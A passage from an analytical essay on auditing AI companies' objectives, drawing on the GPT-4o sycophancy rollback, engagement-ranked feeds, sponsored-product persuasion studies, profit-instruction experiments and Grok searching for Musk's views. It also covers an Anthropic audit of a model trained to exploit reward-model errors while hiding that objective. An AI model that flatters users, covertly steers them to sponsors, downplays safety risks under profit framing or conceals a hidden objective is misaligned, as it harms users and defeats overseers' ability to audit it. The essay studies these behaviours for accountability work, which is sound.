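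Her claim about legal structure is well supported. A single case where a legal form failed is enough to show that it doesn't guarantee good conduct, and the events at OpenAI in November 2023 come close to being one. OpenAI's changes of legal form also let us compare the company before and after each change, which avoids some of the differences between separate companies. But its need for money, its size and its staff changed in the same years, so it is hard to tell what effect the legal form had.

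The claim that all three companies ultimately settle conflicts in favour of financial interest is much stronger, and three companies are a small sample for it. All three also raised enormous sums. A company that refused investors' terms and stayed small would not be among the leaders, so a study of the leaders can't show what such companies do. The choice of conflicts can also skew the result. Researchers who collect cases of broken promises will find that money usually won, because they will miss the cases where a company quietly decided not to sell a product, which are rarely reported.

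One way to avoid this is to compare the three on a decision all of them faced, such as whether to do military work. Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses from its policies in January 2024 and later made its agreement with the Pentagon. Anthropic also sold to the military, but gave up the business when it couldn't get the two restrictions it wanted. If all three cared only about revenue, we would expect Anthropic to have signed without those restrictions.

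This counts against Lévesque's broader conclusion, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's legal form made the difference. Its founders run the company and may have refused for their own reasons, in which case they would have refused at an ordinary corporation too. The trust would deserve some credit if its directors had insisted on the refusal, or had protected the founders from investors who wanted a deal. Board minutes could show whether either happened.

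Andrew Muchin Goldblatt of UCLA reaches a different conclusion about OpenAI in a paper whose abstract appears on LexBlog. He argues that the company's structure does create friction, but that the wrong events trigger it. Delaware designed the public benefit corporation for businesses that wanted to add a public purpose, but OpenAI began with the purpose and adopted the form to make profit legitimate. As a result, some of the legal protections work badly. If Goldblatt is right, a study of product launches alone might find that the structure has no effect, even though it slows the company down on other occasions.

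Some critics of Anthropic outside academia make an argument close to Lévesque's. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contends that fundraising and competition drive the company's decisions more than its formal safety commitments do. Its most useful complaint is that Anthropic has never made clear how it would decide to stop building larger models. Without a stated threshold, Anthropic can continue however bad the news is and still say it would have stopped if things had been worse.

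Lévesque also expects stock-market listings to weaken the companies' incentives to put the mission first, while giving activist shareholders new ways to press for it. To test the first prediction, an auditor could compare how long Anthropic tested each model, and how often it held one back, in the two years before and the two years after the company's listing. Google, which has been publicly traded since 2004, would be a rough comparison, because any change seen at both companies probably had a cause other than Anthropic's listing.

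## Reading the objective from the deployed AI system

A company decides only a few times a year whether to hold back a model, but its products make millions of smaller choices every day, such as which post to show first or whether to tell a user that a business plan is bad. Outsiders can record these choices in bulk and estimate an objective from them, but they have to work out whether that objective came from the developer, the deployer or nobody in particular.

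### From a goal to a product

Suppose the managers of a chatbot company sincerely want to help people. Engineers can't train a model on "help people", so someone has to choose what to measure. The managers' aim passes through several steps before it reaches a user.

| Step | What somebody chooses | Who can usually see it | How another aim can replace the mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | The number that counts as success, such as weekly users | Staff | Managers' bonuses depend on it |
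| Reward signal or ranking weight | What scores well in training, or puts a post at the top of a feed | Staff, and outsiders if the company publishes its code | An easy measure outweighs a better one |
| A/B test | Which of two versions does better with randomly chosen users | Staff | The test ends before any harm appears |
| Launch rule | Who can stop a release, and on what evidence | Staff | Good numbers override a tester's doubts |
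| System prompt | Standing instructions that the deployer adds to each conversation | Anyone, if the company publishes it or the model repeats it | The instructions favour the deployer's sales |

An organisation's stated goal can be replaced in practice without anyone announcing it. If the head of product needs 10% more weekly users to earn a bonus, the company may choose the A/B test variant that brings in more users, regardless of its charter's commitments to humanity. Outsiders mostly see the finished product, and different mistakes or motives can lead to the same product.

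### The update that flattered people

We know unusually much about one case because the company described nearly every step. In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it more *sycophantic*, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. This is how it got out:

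1. OpenAI trains its models on a mixture of reward signals. The update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.
2. The standard tests looked good, but none of the tests before launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it, and its researchers were already studying emotional reliance on chatbots.
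3. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it.
4. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the users' response, and later called this "the wrong call".

OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday, changed the system prompt on Sunday night and began a full withdrawal on Monday.

The first step can go wrong even if nobody wants flattery. In a hypothetical example, two answers each get scores out of 10 for quality and for how much users like them.

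| | Quality | Users' rating | Total with 80% of the weight on quality | Total with 60% on quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid answer | 8 | 5 | 7.4 | 6.8 |
| Flattering answer | 6 | 9 | 6.6 | 7.2 |

Training favours the candid answer until the weight on quality falls below two-thirds, and then it favours the flattering one. An engineer who lowered the weight from 80% to 60% would cause this switch, but might think of the change as listening to users a bit more.

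OpenAI could have launched the model to pursue growth, but the launch also fits managers believing that users' approval showed the model was helping them. The quick withdrawal counts slightly in OpenAI's favour, though a company that cared only about growth would also withdraw a product that embarrassed it. OpenAI mentioned in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so it had a strong incentive to avoid embarrassment.

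The launch decision is more revealing than either. The numbers favoured launching and the testers' judgement did not, and OpenAI followed the numbers. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this failure when one task is easier to measure than another. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when the A/B tests look good. An auditor could list every later launch where testers objected and the numbers were favourable, and count how many OpenAI stopped, since a count of zero would mean the promise had changed very little.

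A company that wants users to return and one that wants their approval can end up training much the same model. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) compared training objectives for a chatbot by how much they raised predicted retention, meaning how likely users were to keep coming back. An objective that rewarded only user agreement achieved 95% of the gain from a mixture of many signals, while training directly on predicted retention achieved less than half of it. These gains were predicted by a model rather than measured in real users, but if they are roughly right, a company could get most of the available gain in retention and still truthfully say that it never trained for retention.

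Other kinds of behaviour may also do well on a metric like time spent. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, predicted that the rest of the conversation would be more than twice as long. This is a correlation, and people who are already attached to a chatbot may both flirt more and write more. Unless somebody intervenes, a company that rewards long conversations will still reward flirting.

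*When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) tried to recover chatbots' objectives from real conversations with GPT-4.1 and two companion services, Character.AI and Replika. It used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from behaviour the rewards that would explain it. Character.AI showed no dominant strategy, probably because its users create their own characters and the data combined them all. An average over thousands of invented characters is nobody's objective, so an auditor would be wrong to treat it as the company's, just as it would be wrong to estimate a single set of preferences for everyone in Sweden.

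### What a social media feed rewards

Social media companies have ranked posts by predicted engagement for years, so outsiders have had longer to audit them. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied 806 Twitter users over two weeks in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from.

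The comparison with the latest tweets matters because an angry feed may only reflect somebody's choice to follow angry accounts. The effects below are in standard deviations, a measure of how much tweets ordinarily vary.

| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with latest tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger in all tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
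| Readers' wish to see tweets like these | +0.06 |
| Readers' wish to see political tweets like these | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. Twitter could therefore say that it was giving people what they wanted, if it judged this by their behaviour. But judged by users' stated preferences, the ranking barely helped overall and made the political tweets worse.

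Milli and colleagues also built a feed from the tweets each person said they valued. It contained less anger and hostility, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents stayed about as common. A company that cared about the public might reasonably hesitate before switching to such a feed, so Twitter's use of engagement doesn't by itself prove indifference. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally, and the alternative feed was drawn from only about 20 tweets per person.

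A later audit shows more clearly how hard it is to infer an owner's motives from a feed. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about their personal values, then measured which values appeared in posts that the ranking promoted.

| Correlation with users' own values | All users | Democrats | Republicans |
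|---|---|---|---|
| Posts that the ranking promoted | −0.15 | −0.23 | −0.04 |

Posts from the accounts people followed had a correlation of 0.30 with their values, and this didn't differ by party. The ranking therefore pushed people's feeds away from their values, and pushed Democrats' feeds further. Elon Musk, who owns X, supported the Republicans in 2024, so one could conclude that he had the feed tilted.

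Epstein and colleagues offer a more mundane explanation. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. People often reply to posts they object to, and Democrats' replies went to posts that clashed with their values more often than Republicans' replies did. The ranking would then show Democrats more posts that annoy them, and they would reply to those too. Replies were only 6.8% of the engagement the researchers recorded, but if the rest had all been likes, a weight of 27 would give replies about two-thirds of the total weight.

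The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested this mechanism directly. X could test it in a week by reducing the weight on replies for a random group of users. If the gap between the parties mostly disappeared, the weight would be the cause, and the remaining question would be whether anyone at X knew and chose not to change it. If the gap stayed, Musk's politics would become a more plausible explanation.

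### When the deployer has something to sell

A chatbot that recommends products can serve the user or whoever pays for the recommendation. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot built on one of five leading models. The researchers secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored.

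With the search engine, 22.4% of people chose a sponsored book, hardly more than the 20% expected if they had ignored the promotion. The share rose to 61.2% with a chatbot that tried to persuade them. Labelling the books "Sponsored" did not significantly reduce the effect, and when the researchers told the model to hide its intent, fewer than 10% of people detected it.

This shows what a deployer could do, but doesn't show that any deployer does it. It makes a promise like Anthropic's to keep advertising out of Claude stronger evidence of the company's goals, because the company is giving up something that works. It also means that user complaints are a poor way to find out whether a company is keeping such a promise.

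Auditors can easily test for this conflict by giving a model the same request with and without an instruction to favour a sponsor. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier study in which most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much, even though the operator had only gently encouraged it. The new study found a similar effect in mostly different models. It also tested four short requests that a user could add. The most effective one cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 in ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models.

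So the models could give the user good advice, but the operator's instruction had stopped them. If they had been bad at comparing prices, rewording the question wouldn't have helped so much.

Siding with the user isn't always better. In *Of Models and Tin Men*, Phelps and Ranson (2023) ran 960 trials in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had to buy something for a customer while representing a company. One customer wanted to rent a Nazi propaganda film, and the models consistently chose a romantic comedy instead. An auditor who counted every refusal to serve the customer as a conflict of interest would have counted this choice as one.

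### Separating the developer's values from the deployer's

The same design can show whose values a product reflects. An auditor holds the task fixed, changes the instructions, and repeats the test on models from different developers. For example, the auditor could give two models the same safety reports and count how often each recommends telling the board.

| | No stated objective | Told to maximise profit |
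|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 78% |
| Model B | 60% | 35% |

The 20-point gap in the first column can't come from the deployer, who gave both models the same instructions. The deployer's instruction caused Model B's 25-point fall in the second row, but Model A fell by only two points. Model B's developer therefore also left the deployer more room to change the model's behaviour, so that developer and the deployer share responsibility for the 35%.

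*The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) describes an experiment of this kind with eight models from different developers. Each model acted as a financial assistant at an invented maker of cleaning products and read reports containing ambiguous warnings. In one report, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but a safety coordinator noted that this was still below the company's threshold for telling the board. Every model read the reports both with and without an extra paragraph in its instructions that gave it the primary objective of maximising profitability. The paragraph also warned equally against raising false alarms and missing real risks.

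In 3,600 trials, some of which used a second version of the profit instruction, the main version made models dismiss the risk 6.8 percentage points more often. Under that version, they recommended telling the board in 60.5% of cases instead of 74.4%. They also rated the same facts as less severe, and a manager who reads only the rating can't tell that the instruction has affected it.

The effect was 20.7 points for OpenAI's o4-mini and above 15 for xAI's Grok 3 Mini, but close to zero for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3. These models are all old now, so the ranking of companies may well have changed. In a small follow-up, So let o4-mini reason for longer, and its shift fell from about 20 points to 3. A deployer who limited reasoning to save computing could therefore get more complacent advice without changing the instructions.

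A further 3,240 trials on four models compared different objectives, without the warning about false alarms.

| Objective in the instructions | Change in how often models dismissed the risk |
|---|---|
| Maximise growth | +9.7 points |
| Maximise profit | +8.3 |
| Sound business judgment | +7.2 |
| Profit plus safety | +6.4 |
| Reasonable diligence | +6.1 |
| Safety only | +0.6 |

According to So, this behaviour shows a failure of alignment rather than simple obedience, because obedient models would have become more cautious when told to put safety first. That is a good argument against simple obedience. But asking for "reasonable diligence", which is not a request for profit, had nearly the same effect as asking for profit, though the estimates for it and for "profit plus safety" narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The models may treat any businesslike instruction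 as a hint that the boss wants fewer alarms. If so, an auditor who finds a complacent model can't conclude that its deployer told it to pursue profit.

Developers also set limits on what a deployer can change. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) gave four models 20 business dilemmas, such as whether to halt production when contamination is legal but rising. Each dilemma had a cautious option and a commercial one. Park ran every dilemma 50 times with neutral wording, and then 50 times each under pressure from shareholders, from rivals and from looming bankruptcy. A reversal means a model mostly chose the cautious option with neutral wording and mostly the commercial one under pressure.

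| Model | Dilemmas where it first favoured caution | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before alignment training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| The same model after it | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (9%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (2%) |

The two Llama rows are the most useful, because they show the same model before and after its developer, Meta, trained it to follow instructions and behave well. The training is the only difference, so Meta's choices caused the change. For the commercial models, nobody outside the company can see the version from before this training.

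Park also calculates the smallest change in behaviour that would produce a reversal. If a model chooses the cautious option with probability p, the change needed is

κ = ½ ln [1 / (4p(1 − p))]

in units of information called nats. It is zero when p is 50%, 0.51 when p is 90% and 1.61 when p is 99%. In the trained Llama model, at least one kind of pressure caused a reversal in two of the four dilemmas with the lowest κ, and in none of the nine with the highest. This isn't very surprising, since a model that almost always gives the same answer has further to move. It does give a deployer a quick way to guess which recommendations no prompt is likely to change.

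Neither commercial model reversed on physical safety or honesty under any pressure, but on harm to third parties, GPT-5 mini reversed in 78% of cases and Claude in 11%. If a product built on GPT-5 mini neglects third parties, an auditor should check the deployer's instructions first.

### How much weight each stakeholder gets

Park also asked the two Llama models to rank shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability in eight business decisions. Before alignment training, the model put shareholders first 69% of the time and customers first 8% of the time. Afterwards, those figures were 28% and 42%. The weights on the five groups were about as unequal as before, but had shifted towards customers.

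Meta may never have intended this shift. The people who rated answers during training might have preferred ones that were considerate towards customers, without thinking about shareholders. The shift shows what the training rewarded, but inferring what Meta intended would require other evidence.

In *Aligning AI Decision-Making with Organizational Values*, Foster and Rawski gave the trained version of the same Llama model 1,000 decisions about wages, prices or social spending. Each decision came with two to five options and the exact gain or loss to each group. They then used a version of McFadden's logit method to estimate how much weight the model gave each group.

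| Weight on | No context | Told that it works for a profit-maximising firm | Told that it works for a nonprofit | Retrained to maximise profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Employees | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Customers | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Society | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.00 |

With no context, the model gave customers the lowest weight of any group, although Park found that the same model ranked them first most often. In Park's task, the model had to say which group matters most, which is more like writing a mission statement. In the other, it had to make a decision with the gains written down. An auditor who ran only one of these tests would have reported the model's values with some confidence, and the other test would have contradicted that report.

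Telling the model that it worked for a profit-maximising firm raised the weight on shareholders by 0.23, but telling it that it worked for a nonprofit lowered that weight by only 0.04. A study by So found a similar imbalance, in which profit instructions changed behaviour but safety instructions had almost no effect. Two studies of mostly small or old models can't establish a general rule, but a charity that writes its mission into a system prompt shouldn't assume that this has much effect on the model's behaviour.

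The model's weight on employees was still 0.27 after Foster and Rawski retrained it on 10,000 examples in which only shareholders counted. The remaining weight probably comes from Meta's training or from the model's pretraining text, because the new deployer was trying to remove it.

### Asking the model what it wants

It would be much easier to ask a model for its priorities. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) checked whether the answers can be trusted. It used four medical diagnosis tasks and four models, two of which were GPT-5 with different amounts of reasoning.

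For each patient, the researchers separately asked a model for the probability of illness and for a choice between ill, not ill and defer. They needed both because a model might miss an illness either because it assigns the illness a low probability or because it puts a small penalty on missing one. They then used the logit method to find the penalties for a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral that best explained the choices.

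When a model cannot defer, and missing an illness is r times as bad as a false alarm, the model should diagnose illness whenever the probability of illness is above 1/(1 + r). If the stated ratio is 10, the threshold should be about 9%. If the model instead starts diagnosing illness at 25%, its choices imply a ratio of only 3.

| Model | Decisions that match the costs it reports | Decisions that match the costs fitted to its choices |
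|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% |

The comparison somewhat favours the fitted costs, because the researchers chose them to match these same decisions. But the reported costs match the decisions poorly even without that comparison, and they tended to exaggerate how much worse a missed illness was than a false alarm. A model's description of its priorities, like the official goals in a company's annual report, is a poor guide to its decisions.

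The researchers also told the models how much weight to give each kind of error. The models' choices usually moved in the right direction, but often too little or too far, and in a minority of cases they moved the wrong way. A deployer who sincerely instructs a model to treat missed illnesses as four times as bad as false alarms can therefore get a product that treats them as only twice as bad. An auditor should read the instruction before blaming the deployer for the result.

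Yamin and colleagues also found that including a probability in the prompt made the models more decisive, as if the penalty for deferring had increased. An auditor's estimate of the objective therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt, so the auditor should test the model with the prompt the deployer uses.

### What outsiders can't find by asking

All these methods work from outside, by watching what a model does. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much such methods can uncover when a model doesn't reveal its objective. They trained a model to do whatever it believed would score well with the software that rates answers during training, including exploiting that software's mistakes. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

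Three teams had the model's parameters and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not find it.

Four teams are a small sample, and the fourth may have been unlucky. The three successful teams also had an advantage that real auditors may lack, because the researchers had planted one peculiar objective and the training data contained clues to it. A real company's objective might be spread over dozens of reward signals, none of which looks odd. Still, nearly everyone who audits a commercial chatbot is in the fourth team's position. In the GPT-4o case, an outsider could have noticed the flattery, but only OpenAI could see that users' ratings had more influence on training than before.

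### When the system looks for its owner's views

In July 2025 people noticed that Grok 4, a model from Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. The data scientist Jeremy Howard found that 54 of the 64 citations in one answer about Israel and Palestine were about Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025).

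Willison (2025), in *Grok*, asked Grok which side it supported in the Israel-Palestine conflict and requested a one-word answer. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the conflict and answered "Israel". Its system prompt, which Grok would readily repeat, didn't mention Musk and contained an instruction to look for sources representing all sides. This is evidence against the obvious explanation that xAI had told Grok to consult Musk's views. For another user, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine".

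Willison also described Grok's response to "who should one support" instead of "who do you support". Grok ran several searches, none reported as a search for Musk's views, and produced a long comparison of both sides. The change in wording kept the task nearly fixed, so the different result suggests that the model's idea of its own identity affected what it searched for. Willison guessed that the model had information that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI, and so treated Musk's opinion as relevant to its own.

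xAI confirmed most of this a few days later. It said that the model reasoned that it had no opinions as an AI, and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so as "to align itself with the company". xAI added an instruction to rely on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. It also said that the behaviour was not its desired policy and that it was working on a fix to the model itself, as The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk’s views* (2025) reports.

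Grok's training could have rewarded agreement with Musk even though the prompt contains no such instruction. The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions* notes that Musk had tried to make Grok challenge what he sees as "woke" orthodoxy. But someone secretly training Grok to agree with him would probably have hidden the searches from users. Most likely, nobody asked for this behaviour, and the model substituted its owner's views for the company's stated aim of seeking truth.

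Grok had only public posts as evidence. Companies now give AI agents access to their email, meeting notes and staff appraisals, and ask them to act as the organisation would want. An agent that is good at this will learn the operative goals that Manley had to work out from appraisals and interviews. It may learn them better than any outside auditor could, and may then pursue them.

Suppose an AI developer's records contain 100 disputes over whether to delay a launch for more testing, and managers sided with the product team in 80. If nothing else distinguishes the cases, an agent that predicts the most likely decision will side with the product team in all 100. The next version of the agent will then learn from records that include these recommendations. The agent will also copy the managers' mistakes, because, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved, behaviour alone can't separate a goal from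 an error in pursuing it.

The managers may not notice, because the agent keeps recommending what they would probably have done anyway. Writing the mission into the agent's instructions might help, but the safety and nonprofit instructions had only weak effects, so it is worth testing whether it does.

An auditor could check this by running the agent twice on the same 20 launch decisions and test results, first with only the charter and then with the managers' past decisions as well. If the agent recommended delay 15 times in the first run and 6 times in the second, the auditor would have at least nine cases to raise with the managers. In some of these cases, the past decisions might show a good reason not to wait, such as a cheaper safeguard that the people who wrote the charter never thought of. For the rest, the managers would have to explain why seeing their past decisions made the agent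 less careful.

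## Legal duties and powers that bring evidence out

An auditor could run that comparison only with records of the managers' past decisions, which companies rarely hand over. The law can force companies to disclose some of these records and can penalise lies about others. But each legal tool is available only to certain people, such as a shareholder, a state attorney general or an opponent in a lawsuit, and what they learn may never reach anyone else. They also usually want to know whether the company broke a rule, and a company can follow every rule while pursuing something other than its mission.

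### Enforcing the duty to balance

Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Section 366 of the Delaware Code requires such a company to send its stockholders a statement at least every two years on how it has served its public benefit and the people it affects. The statement must give the board's objectives, the standards it chose for measuring progress, and facts about the results.

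The board picks the objectives and the standards. As Ebrahim (2026) points out, it also decides which benefits and harms to report. He describes the report as annual and public, but Delaware law doesn't require it to be either. Anthropic publishes a public benefit report anyway. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) criticises its disclosures of this kind for describing effort instead of results.

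An auditor can still learn something by comparing a company's successive statements. Suppose a company reports in 2026 how many models it delayed after they failed a safety test, but in 2028 reports how many charities use its products instead. The board has dropped a measure that could embarrass it, and should have to explain why.

Only stockholders can sue to enforce the duty to balance. Section 367 requires those suing to own at least 2% of the company's shares between them, or $2 million worth if the company is listed and that is less. At a valuation of $852 billion, 2% of OpenAI is worth about $17 billion, so only the Foundation, the largest investors or a big group of employees could realistically sue. Anthropic's listing lowered its threshold to $2 million worth, or about 24,000 shares at the offer price. A charity that cared about the mission could buy that many, but it would then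 face the legal protection for directors that defeated the shareholders in the Drakes Landing case.

Stockholders may learn more by asking to inspect the company's books and records, which Delaware allows for a proper purpose such as investigating suspected misconduct. The state narrowed this right in 2025, and it now mostly covers formal documents, such as minutes and board papers. Those could show whether the directors discussed a danger before a launch, but they usually won't include executives' emails to each other. The company can also insist that the stockholder keep the documents confidential.

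### California's agreement with OpenAI

State attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could review OpenAI's restructuring because OpenAI has a nonprofit parent. Anthropic doesn't have one, so no attorney general supervises it in this way. Willison notes that Anthropic also doesn't have to file the yearly tax documents that showed how OpenAI's mission had changed.

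California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, investigated OpenAI's plans for about a year and a half, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). He then agreed not to object, on terms recorded in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025):

- On safety and security issues, the for-profit's board may consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests.
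- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The for-profit must give the Foundation the staff and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what it needs, the Foundation's board decides.
- The for-profit must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.
- Senior managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter.
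- The Foundation must give Bonta 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of mission or of control.

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists parallel terms, including advance notice of significant changes in governance.

The restriction on OpenAI's safety decisions is much stronger than the ordinary duty to balance, because it requires the company to give shareholders' interest in revenue no weight. In the invented release model, each extra $100 million of expected revenue raised the log-odds of release by 0.8. An auditor with the records could check whether, among AI models with the same risk score, those with higher expected revenue were more likely to be released.

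OpenAI could reply that revenue serves the mission and so still counts. It could also treat a launch as an ordinary product decision, since it hasn't published how it interprets "safety and security". Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, wants OpenAI to publish the contract that gives the committee its powers. Publishing it would be easy for OpenAI and would show which decisions the restriction covers.

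The evidence on compliance so far is uneven.

| Term | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A second director who serves only the Foundation, by late October 2026 | Paul Christiano joined on September 9 |
| Power to delay or halt releases | The committee formally asked for two delays |
| Staff and resources for the Foundation | Critics found no sign of staff dedicated to overseeing the company |
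| First annual public report on the mission | Due around the end of October; no obvious sign of it |

OpenAI did somewhat more than the agreement required when it appointed Christiano. Its critics are right that the appointment met only the minimum number of directors, but the agreement didn't require the new director to know anything about AI safety, and Christiano is a specialist in it. Stokel-Walker reports that he also attends the for-profit's board as a non-voting observer. The agreement guaranteed that right only to the committee's chair. OpenAI appointed him weeks after the Hugging Face attack, when it badly needed to reassure people.

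Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified about the two delays during Elon Musk's lawsuit. He added that the committee's requests for more information had held up other models, and that nobody had objected. This is the best public evidence that the committee does anything, but how strong it is depends on how much the delays cost the company. Managers who cared only about revenue wouldn't object to an extra week for a model that engineers were still struggling to finish, though they probably would object to two months while a rival was launching. Outsiders don't know when or why the committee delayed models, or for how long.

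They also don't know whether the committee had heard about warning signs before the Hugging Face attack. Its members are part-time directors. Not For Private Gain found that the Foundation had hired people to make grants but saw no evidence that anyone was helping the committee oversee the company. Leaving the committee without staff would be a good way to weaken it while keeping to the letter of the agreement, but it could also happen at a new charity in a hurry to start giving money away.

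The agreement sends disputes to a San Francisco court, but it specifies no penalty and gives the public no right to sue. In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups, could only ask Bonta in a letter to revisit the deal. His office may have learned much from its meetings with OpenAI's managers, but those meetings are not public. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well such companies are governed because they are "not required to make very much public".

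Even so, the agreement gave outsiders more to check than before. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) said the result was contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but substantially better than the original plan.

### What a company has to tell investors

An American company that wants to sell shares to the public must file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The prospectus must include audited accounts, executives' pay, the main owners and the main risks, along with anything else a reasonable investor would consider important. Investors can sue over a false statement that matters, so executives have a much stronger reason to be accurate in a prospectus than in a blog post.

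Much of what outsiders know about Anthropic's finances and voting rights comes from its prospectus. Token Runner also used the prospectus to check the company's promises to give shares away against terms that the company's lawyers had approved.

The risk warnings are less informative. Chakravorti reports that they take up 69,800 of the filing's 240,000 words, including one that people may use Anthropic's own statements about AI risk against it in court. Lawyers list every danger they can think of, because a warning helps protect the company if the harm occurs. Executives would therefore include a warning about rogue AI agents whether or not they were worried about them.

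Chakravorti mainly objects that Anthropic describes harms only in terms of how they might harm Anthropic. He has compiled a register of 103 AI risks with Oxfam, and he observes that Anthropic mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills. He proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about harms to everybody else. Some of his examples, such as a Dutch fraud algorithm that wrongly flagged people, involve other organisations' systems, and it isn't obvious why Anthropic should have to report on those.

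He is right about the gap, though, and it follows from the legal test. If a model helped somebody do $100 million of damage to strangers, and nobody could make the developer pay, a developer worth more than $1 trillion could reasonably conclude that its investors didn't need to know.

The prospectus also doesn't specify who would decide whether to release a powerful but dangerous model. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board. An auditor can't tell whose goals a release reflects without knowing who made the decision.

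Anthropic will now have to report regularly. The Associated Press' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* quotes Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, who expects to learn a lot more because investors will keep asking questions and companies want their trust. Investors will mostly ask about profits, but they may well also ask why a model is late. The same article mentions that Google featured its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus. The motto wasn't legally binding there, so an auditor should give a slogan in a prospectus the same weight as a slogan anywhere else.

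*42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI filed its own IPO paperwork confidentially in June 2026. Under SEC rules, OpenAI must publish the filing at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors. In September, Not For Private Gain still described the listing as reportedly planned for 2027 or sooner.

A public filing would help clarify Sam Altman's outside investments. SEC rules require a company to disclose deals above $120,000 in which a director or executive has a material interest, but they generally exempt a deal if the person's only connection with the other company is a stake below 10%. OpenAI might therefore not have to disclose its computing contract with Cerebras, in which Altman held only $3.2 million of shares. *OpenAI Report Card* says that ten state attorneys general have asked the SEC to examine his dealings before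 OpenAI goes public.

### What Elon Musk's lawsuit brought out

During the *discovery* stage of an American lawsuit, each side can demand the other's documents and question its people under oath. This can produce the kind of private record that Shapiro and Wilson used to study central bankers.

Musk claimed that Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust by abandoning the founding mission and profiting from it. He wanted up to $150 billion returned to the nonprofit and both men removed. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that after a three-week trial, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that he had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it immediately. Musk's lawyer promised to appeal.

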